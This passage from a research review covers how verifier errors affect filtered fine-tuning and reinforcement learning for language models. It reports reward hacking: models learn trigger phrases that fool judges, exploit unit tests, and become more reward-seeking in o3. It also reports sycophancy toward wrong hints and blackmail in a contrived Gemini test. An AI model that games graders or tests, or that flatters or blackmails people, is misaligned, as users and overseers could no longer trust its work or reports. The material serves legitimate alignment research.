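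### Experiments with filtered fine-tuning

*The Verifier is the Curriculum* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on verifier errors in filtered fine-tuning. The researchers first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 111 reference projects to write complete video games. In each round, the model wrote eight versions of every game. The researchers kept the versions that launched without an error, then started again from the base model and trained it on these versions and the reference projects.

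On types of game that were not in the training data, the share that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6%, 30.9% and 42.2% over three rounds. A repeat of the first round used a weaker check, which only opened and closed the project and ignored errors in the code. It accepted 887 of 888 games, although only 73 of them launched cleanly. Its TPR/FPR was almost exactly 1, so the odds rule predicts no gain. Trained on the same number of examples as in the original first round, the model scored 8.6%.

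A second set of experiments used programming problems with hidden unit tests. A 4-billion-parameter model initially solved these problems 20.4% of the time. Zhou and colleagues replaced some correct programs in the training data with wrong ones, keeping the same problems and the same total of 1,300 generated programs.

| Correct programs in the generated data | Gain in accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
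| 100% | 7.4 points |
| 87.5% | 6.3 points |
| 75% | 5.4 points |
| 50% | 3.6 points |
| 25% | 1.9 points |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. It is also far smaller than the odds rule suggests, since an ideal student trained only on correct programs would always be right. Real fine-tuning only partly fits a model to its training data, and every training set here also included the same human solutions.

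The effect of training on wrong programs depended on how wrong they were. Training on programs that passed at least half of the tests, but not all, still raised accuracy by 2.1 points. Training on programs that merely had valid syntax left accuracy unchanged and reduced the share of problems the model could solve in eight attempts by 3.2 points. A program with one small bug probably still contains much of a correct solution, which a right-or-wrong label doesn't reflect.

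False negatives had little effect on accuracy. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs for every problem changed it by only 0.03 points, while letting in a quarter of false positives lowered it by 1.58 points. This fits the odds rule, in which a lower TPR does no harm if the FPR is zero. However, the comparison kept the number of training examples constant. If the model has found only one correct solution to a hard question, rejecting it removes the question from the training data.

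Quadrupling the number of samples added 1.6 points when the verifier accepted only programs that passed every test, but had no measurable effect when passing half of the tests was enough.

*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) reports a less favourable result from fine-tuning another 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on different sets of 5,000 solutions. Every set lowered the model's accuracy on a single attempt. Solutions that had passed stronger tests lowered it less than random solutions did, and they raised the chance of success within five or ten attempts. A good verifier therefore does not guarantee that fine-tuning will help. Reinforcement learning with the stronger tests improved the model, while using an older set of tests made it worse.

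Zhou and colleagues also compared the two kinds of mistake in GRPO at equal values of $J$. False negatives produced larger gradients than false positives, and these gradients pushed the model away from correct solutions. Filtered fine-tuning discards a correct solution that the verifier rejects, while reinforcement learning makes the model less likely to produce it.

### Random errors in reinforcement learning

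Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) take the optimistic view of verifier errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short Python problems with GRPO and measured its average score on unit tests, which was 0.890 with correct verdicts. Reversing all the verdicts in a randomly chosen share of the groups changed the score by less than 1 percentage point when that share was 20% or lower, and by about 2 points when it was 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

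Reversing every verdict in a group reverses the direction of that group's update. If this happens to a share $p$ of groups, the average update is $1-2p$ times the correct one, so at 20% noise it has the right direction and 60% of the correct size. Reversing the verdicts on individual solutions was more harmful. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.900 without noise, although the lower figure comes from only two runs.

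Plesner and colleagues drew new noise every time the model saw a problem, so there was no pattern for it to learn. Their main experiment resembles that of Rad and colleagues in this respect. Plesner and colleagues note that their experiment does not cover lasting blind spots in the verifier.

When the verifier was a language model instead, the results depended on which one was used. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a score of 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the judge kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the smaller judge's accepted programs were wrong. Each result comes from a single run, which does not show exactly how the trained model's programs earned undeserved rewards.

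### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately tested such patterns in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error random if it depends only on whether the solution is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or the text of the solution. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce that behavior.

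They used reinforcement learning to train two small models on sums with decimals and added one error at a time to a perfect verifier:

- Random errors at moderate rates delayed learning but hardly affected the final accuracy.
- When the verifier rejected correct answers in a common format, the model first learned to avoid the format and then learned arithmetic almost as well as before.
- When it accepted answers that were close to the right one, the FPR rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every solution then earned the full reward, so there was little left to learn from, and accuracy levelled off too low.
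- When it accepted any solution that contained a certain word, the result depended on the word. With "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. With "python", it fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a perfect verifier.

The difference between the words comes from what tends to accompany them. A model can begin with "Certainly" and still work through the sum. But to produce "python", it learned to write what looked like a program, followed by an invented output. Training reinforced this habit, which displaced real calculation.

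The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. A trigger that the model rarely uses has a low false positive rate at first, but reinforcement learning makes the trigger more common. In one case, a verifier that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer led to collapse, while one that accepted errors on both sides made more mistakes but led only to a plateau.

In the studies they reviewed, Gupta and Joshi find that random errors mostly delay learning, while exploitable false positives cause plateaus or collapse. In one case, a language-model judge tended to accept solutions that opened with certain phrases. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:".

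These findings are compatible with those of Plesner and colleagues. If the verifier's errors are random, every wrong solution has the same chance of a reward, so the model cannot raise the FPR by changing how it writes, and $J$ stays constant. If the errors are exploitable, the verifier rewards some wrong solutions more than others, and training shifts the model towards them until $J$ shrinks or turns negative.

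A lasting error is not always exploitable. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, gaps in a set of unit tests inflated the training reward, but the share of wrong programs that passed did not grow over 800 steps, and accuracy on new problems was unaffected. Random errors can also do serious harm. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. Most of the evidence comes from one family of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a version of Qwen. Gupta and Joshi also note that no theory yet covers exploitable errors in group-normalised reinforcement learning.

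Filtered fine-tuning probably gives exploitable errors less time to spread. It usually runs for a few rounds, and in the idealised example the undetectable error made up only 6.4% of solutions after three rounds. Reinforcement learning updates the model hundreds of times and samples from it throughout. But reinforcement learning often follows fine-tuning, so a small flaw in the fine-tuning data can matter later. In another study in the review, researchers fine-tuned six models on task records, 1.2% of which contained an exploit of the tests. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two of the six models began to exploit the tests within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

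## Errors that survive a correct final answer

An answer key checks only a solution's final answer, but fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole text, including its reasoning, method and tone. Even a verifier that never accepts a wrong answer therefore does not directly check most of what the model learns.

A short formula describes what happens to everything the verifier ignores. Let $s(a)$ measure some property of a solution $a$, such as whether its reasoning contains a gap, and let $T$ be the model's average level of that property. Let $\omega(a)=\pi'(a)/\pi(a)$ be the factor by which training changes the solution's probability. Then

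$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s).$$

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive this result for reinforcement learning and point out that it is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. In the ideal update of filtered fine-tuning, $\omega$ is $1/\alpha$ for accepted solutions and 0 for rejected ones, so for a single question the formula becomes

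$$\Delta T=\mathbb E[s\mid\text{accepted}]-\mathbb E[s].$$

Suppose a model solves a question 40% of the time, and the phrase "it is easy to see" occurs in 30% of its correct solutions and 10% of its wrong ones. The phrase then appears in 18% of all solutions but 30% of those kept after filtering for correct answers. If it were equally common in correct and wrong solutions, filtering would not change its frequency.

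### Right answers from wrong reasoning

On multiple-choice questions, filtering by final answer can keep many solutions with bad reasoning, even when the answer key is perfect. Suppose each question has four options. The model works the problem out properly in 20% of its attempts and is always right when it does. It guesses in the other 80%, and a quarter of those guesses are right. Lucky guesses therefore make up 20% of all attempts, the same share as sound solutions. Half of the solutions in the filtered training set are then guesses, even though all of their answers are correct.

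Repeated sampling adds more solutions that reach the correct answer through faulty reasoning. If the model can only guess at a question and has a one-in-four chance of being right, eight samples include at least one right answer with probability $1-0.75^8\approx90\%$. Most questions the model cannot solve therefore enter the training set with reasoning that does not support the answer.

Whether guessing becomes more common over several rounds depends on how often it reaches the correct answer compared with proper working. Suppose proper working always succeeds and guessing succeeds 25% of the time. If the student learns methods rather than answers to particular questions, and uses them in the proportions in which they occur in the training set, each round multiplies the odds of proper working by $1/0.25=4$. Its share rises from 20% to 50%, 80% and 94% over three rounds, and guessing gradually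 disappears.

On harder questions, self-training can instead make careful work rarer. If careful work leads to the right answer only 20% of the time and guessing does so 25% of the time, each round multiplies the odds of careful work by $0.20/0.25=0.8$. A model that starts by working carefully in half of its attempts does so in only about 10% after ten rounds. Its accuracy rises slightly, from 22.5% to 24.5%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would see an improvement.

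Flawed solutions are also common when the answers are much harder to guess. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sampled solutions from three models, with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, on competition problems and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to look for invalid steps. It found them in 20% to 40% of the solutions with correct answers. They were most common on problems that the sampled model rarely solved, where lucky guesses would be expected to make up a larger share of the correct answers.

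Ding and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of the solutions with correct answers were flawed throughout training, so the number of these flawed solutions grew. The result comes from one run, and another model judged which solutions were flawed. It also does not show what happens over rounds of filtered fine-tuning, although both methods favour solutions with correct final answers.

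The flaws in solutions that reach the correct answer vary widely in severity. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), four annotators sorted the faults in correctly answered problems from a 4-billion-parameter model trained on final answers. The largest group, 34 of 131, were steps taken without checking that they were allowed, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. The paper calls another 21 miracle steps, because the reasoning made no progress and the right result then appeared without any derivation.

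Memory may explain many of the miracle steps. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers, the right one was among them for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, AIME, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with miracle steps and 63% of problems with other faults. A model that has seen a problem before may recall the answer, fail to derive it, and write it down anyway. Training based on final answers rewards this recall as much as a real derivation.

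The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tracked how much models' answers depended on their reasoning and how verifiable that reasoning was. On tasks where both measures were low at the end of training, models trained to answer without reasoning gained about as much accuracy as models trained to reason. A round of supervised training improved both measures during the reinforcement learning that followed.

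### Checking the steps

A developer can reject solutions with invalid steps as well as those with wrong answers. In the first multiple-choice example, a step checker that accepts 90% of the sound solutions and 20% of the lucky guesses would raise the share of sound solutions in the training set from 50% to 82%.

To catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer, a verifier has to learn from something other than final answers. Kato and colleagues point out that most self-training methods treat reasoning as correct whenever the answer is. Their own verifier learned from an answer key, so lucky guesses were labeled as correct reasoning, and the verifier had no direct way to learn to distinguish them from derivations.

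Step checkers also make mistakes. Ding and colleagues found that many existing models flagged trivial issues, such as unsimplified fractions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter checker to locate the first error in a solution, with a smaller penalty the closer its guess was to the actual error. During reinforcement learning, a right answer with sound reasoning earned a reward of 1, a right answer with flawed reasoning earned 0, and a wrong answer earned −1.

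The algorithm compares each reward with its group's average, so the effect of giving a flawed solution zero changes as the model improves. In a group with two sound solutions, one flawed and five wrong, the average is −0.375, and training makes the flawed solution more likely. With five sound and two wrong instead, the average rises to +0.375, and training makes the flawed solution less likely. Ding and colleagues chose this scheme because flawed solutions seemed to speed up learning at first and hold it back later. In an earlier trial that treated them as failures from the start, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up ahead. With the new rewards, the share of flawed solutions fell, and scores rose on two sets of competition problems and a set of science questions.

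Mang and colleagues instead scored each solution against a list of requirements written for that problem. Miracle steps were 71% less frequent than with training on final answers alone. The share of AIME problems with at least one soundly reasoned, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%.

Other fields allow more mechanical checks. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) taught a model to state its intermediate claims about chess positions in a fixed format, then checked the claims against a chess engine. Without that format, reinforcement learning on outcomes alone led to shortcuts that varied with the length of reasoning allowed. *VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the steps of logical arguments into a form that a program can verify, and reports average gains over strong baselines of 6.39% for a Qwen3 model and 5.00% for a Llama 3.1 model on six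 benchmarks. These results suggest that step checks can raise accuracy as well as the quality of the reasoning, but they come from mathematics, chess and formal logic, where it is unusually clear what counts as a valid step.

### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

A model can also lose correct ways of solving a problem, even if all its reasoning is sound, but the ideal update does not cause this loss. Suppose the model solves a question by method A 30% of the time, by method B 9% and by method C 1%, and is wrong the other 60%. The ideal update divides each correct share by the acceptance rate of 40%, giving 75%, 22.5% and 2.5%. Method C becomes more common, and method A remains 30 times as likely as method C. In a second round every solution passes, so the shares stay the same.

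The ideal update therefore never narrows the range of correct solutions. If training does narrow it, the cause must be some difference between real training and the ideal.

A finite sample is one such departure. Eight attempts at the question include method C only 7.7% of the time, so a student that copies its training set exactly usually loses the method after one round. When method C does appear, it is overrepresented, so its average share over many runs stays the same. Each run still drifts towards a single method. If every round trains on $K$ accepted solutions, the chance that two correct solutions use different methods is multiplied by $1-1/K$ per round, on average. With $K=8$, it falls from 39% to 20% in five rounds.

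This calculation treats the question on its own. A network that learns the same three methods from a thousand similar questions has thousands of samples, so such drift would hardly affect it. Methods that suit only a few questions are more at risk.

The rule for choosing among accepted solutions can matter more. The table gives each method's share of the training set, assuming four accepted solutions per question and many similar questions.

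| Solutions kept for each question | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four, or one at random | 75% | 22.5% | 2.5% |
| One for each method that occurs | 57.5% | 36.9% | 5.6% |
| Only one, from the likeliest method that occurs | 99.6% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Keeping one randomly chosen solution per question doesn't distort the overall mix of methods, although each question then has only one example. Keeping the solution to which the model assigns the highest probability almost eliminates methods B and C. Keeping the shortest solution would do the same if method A were the shortest. Removing duplicates, as Yuan and colleagues did, instead increases the share of methods B and C.

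The optimiser is the remaining cause. Suppose the model stores one adjustable score for each method and one for the wrong answers, and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. A gradient step of size 1 on the accepted solutions changes each score by its target probability minus its current probability. Method A's score rises by $0.75-0.30=0.45$ and method C's by $0.025-0.01=0.015$, so method A becomes 46 times as likely as method C, up from 30 times. If training continued to the optimum, the ratio would return to 30, but developers usually stop after a few passes to avoid overfitting.

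Reinforcement learning has the same initial bias toward the common method, and its objective does not correct it. Every mixture of correct solutions earns the full reward, so once the other methods have become rarer, the reward does not restore them. Small groups of samples make this worse, because the algorithm cannot reward a correct method that does not occur among them. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses this finite-sample case.

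Some developers reward variety directly. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026) trains models to solve industrial optimisation problems and gives correct solutions a larger bonus if their strategy is rare among the successful attempts. Wrong solutions get no bonus, and neither do programs whose strategy differs from the one declared, since a model could otherwise earn the bonus by relabelling the same method. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) instead selects varied solutions for the fine-tuning that precedes reinforcement learning.

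### Whether training extends what a model can solve

Lost variety matters most for questions outside the training set. Suppose only method C works on a certain kind of hard question, and the model tries it 1% of the time. The model has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training on easier questions reduces the use of method C to 0.2%, that chance falls to 12%. Accuracy on a single attempt may rise at the same time, because method A works on nearly everything else.

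Researchers look for this pattern with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled solutions is correct. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions that its base model could already reach, and *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* cites their work as evidence that such training narrows a model's range of outputs. *MS-TTRL* (2026) notes that in several studies pass@1 rose while pass@$k$ fell for larger $k$. The effect was milder in ProofOptimizer, where reinforcement learning lost its lead over expert iteration at 32 attempts.

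*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* found a growing variety of working programs, and *HARDTESTGEN* found gains over several attempts. These results are evidence against a general narrowing, but both experiments involved programming and fairly small values of $k$, so neither rules out losses that appear only after hundreds of attempts.

Large values of $k$ create a different problem because pass@$k$ also counts lucky answers. A program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would "solve" 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts. Language models do not guess this way, but Mang and colleagues observed the effect in a trained model. Its ordinary pass@$k$ kept rising with more attempts, while the version that also required sound reasoning was much lower and seemed to level off at around 64. When a base model overtakes its trained successor at very large $k$,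 part of its lead may therefore come from right answers with bad reasoning.

Whether a self-training loop can teach a model something new is also not clear-cut, because the loop can extend the model's practical abilities even if it only reweights solutions the model could already produce. A language model that samples freely gives almost every text some probability, so "cannot solve" usually means "would need too many attempts". If training raises the success rate on a question from 1% to 10%, pass@8 rises from 8% to 57%, but a patient enough developer could have found a solution by sampling the original model. If training on a series of easier questions raises the success rate from one in a billion to one in ten, the original model could still have produced a solution in principle, but no one could have found it by sampling.

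### Traits that go with correct answers

Some properties that have nothing to do with solving the problem still occur more often in accepted solutions, and the Price equation predicts that training will make them more common. Soubki and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, which here means giving whatever answer the user suggests. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on arithmetic questions with four options, some of them preceded by a hint such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the answer was right.

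The models then answered 512 test questions with hints that were always wrong. Models trained with hints that were right at least half of the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. Models trained without hints, or with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, ended up ignoring them. With four options, a hint that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so following it brings no advantage. Early in training, following a hint that was right half of the time probably gave this small model the right answer more often than its own arithmetic did.

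The sum of the covariances over the 100 training steps matched the change in sycophancy to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the hint always determines the answer. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features of a 2-billion-parameter model's internal activity during training on school mathematics. Features that initially correlated with correct answers generally became stronger, and those that correlated with wrong answers generally became weaker, mostly within the first five steps.

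The equation describes a change between two versions of a model once both exist. It doesn't forecast that change, and the correlation between a trait and correctness can itself change during training. But before each round, developers can compare how often an unwanted trait occurs in accepted solutions and in all solutions.

### What happens to traits without a filter

If no filter favours a trait, copying alone rarely strengthens it. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, where "idempotent" means that repeating an operation has no further effect. They gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism, sycophancy, contempt for humanity and a mystical, effusive tone. Each model then wrote the training data for the next. A language model scored each trait from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth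 round or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

The results depended on the kind of training:

- In ordinary fine-tuning on answers to personal questions, with a restart from the original model each round, traits mostly persisted or faded. Optimism grew in one setup with 24 initial examples but nearly vanished with 26. When the researchers repeated that run ten times from the same first model, with different random numbers, it never grew.
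- In training on freely written documents, which they tried with three of the traits, 12 of 270 trials showed amplification.
- In direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another, they tried four traits. The favoured responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When each round continued from the previous model, optimism and the mystical tone grew reliably, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, they mostly did not grow.

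Amplification in the first two kinds of training usually made the text less coherent. One model that reached almost the highest score for optimism wrote little except lucky emojis. DPO made sentences much shorter but kept the text more coherent, so a developer would be less likely to notice the amplification.

The Price equation offers a simple explanation. Plain imitation does not systematically weight optimistic responses more than others, so the covariance between optimism and weight is zero apart from sampling noise and imperfect copying. DPO compares responses that have the trait with responses that mostly lack it, so every round shifts the model in the same direction.

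The supervised loops in these experiments had no check for correctness, so they show only the effect of copying. Filtered fine-tuning also selects for correct answers, which favors any trait correlated with them in every round where some solutions fail. Restarting from the base model would probably help less than it did with DPO, because training on the accepted solutions passes the trait to the restarted model. The experiments also used small datasets and only 12 test questions per trait, so they could easily have missed slow changes.

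### Traits that pass through filtered data

Filtering out every visible sign of a trait may still not stop the trait from spreading. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from its teacher's outputs even though the data never mention the trait and may be about something else. Engels and Nanda (2026) write in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that the effect arises when teacher and student start from the same initial model. Filtered fine-tuning nearly always meets this condition, because the teacher is an earlier version of the student or shares its base model.

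Engels and Nanda studied three unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini that had undergone only supervised fine-tuning: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering the training data to remove them often worked surprisingly poorly. They traced the confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written the data. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. Their post is an informal research update, and they could not identify which features of the data were responsible for the behaviours.

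In a self-training loop, this kind of transfer would preserve a trait rather than strengthen it, since the student can at most become like its teacher. That fits the persistence Roe and colleagues observed. But the transfer weakens one benefit of restarting from the base model, because a trait from an earlier round could return through data that look harmless.

*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) reports a case in which a trait grew even though the filter removed every bad outcome. The researchers sampled solutions from a model with a prompt that encouraged it to exploit the tests, discarded every solution that did so, and trained the model on the rest without that encouragement in the prompt. The model became more likely to exploit tests. Because sampling and training used different prompts, the accepted solutions could carry more of the trait than the model's ordinary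 solutions did, for example in how they discussed the tests. An ordinary loop samples and trains with the same prompt, so it lacks this source of change. STaR is closer to this case because it also removes its hints from the prompt before training.

### Which traits spread

Traits that help on many kinds of task may be the most likely to spread. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for separately measuring each training pressure behind a change in a trait. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. If a model trains equally on 50 kinds of task, only a fiftieth of the training reinforces a shortcut that works on one kind, while all of it reinforces a general strategy.

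One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and does that instead of what its users intended. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can dominate after training even if it is very rare at the start, provided that the tasks are diverse enough. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning increased reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.
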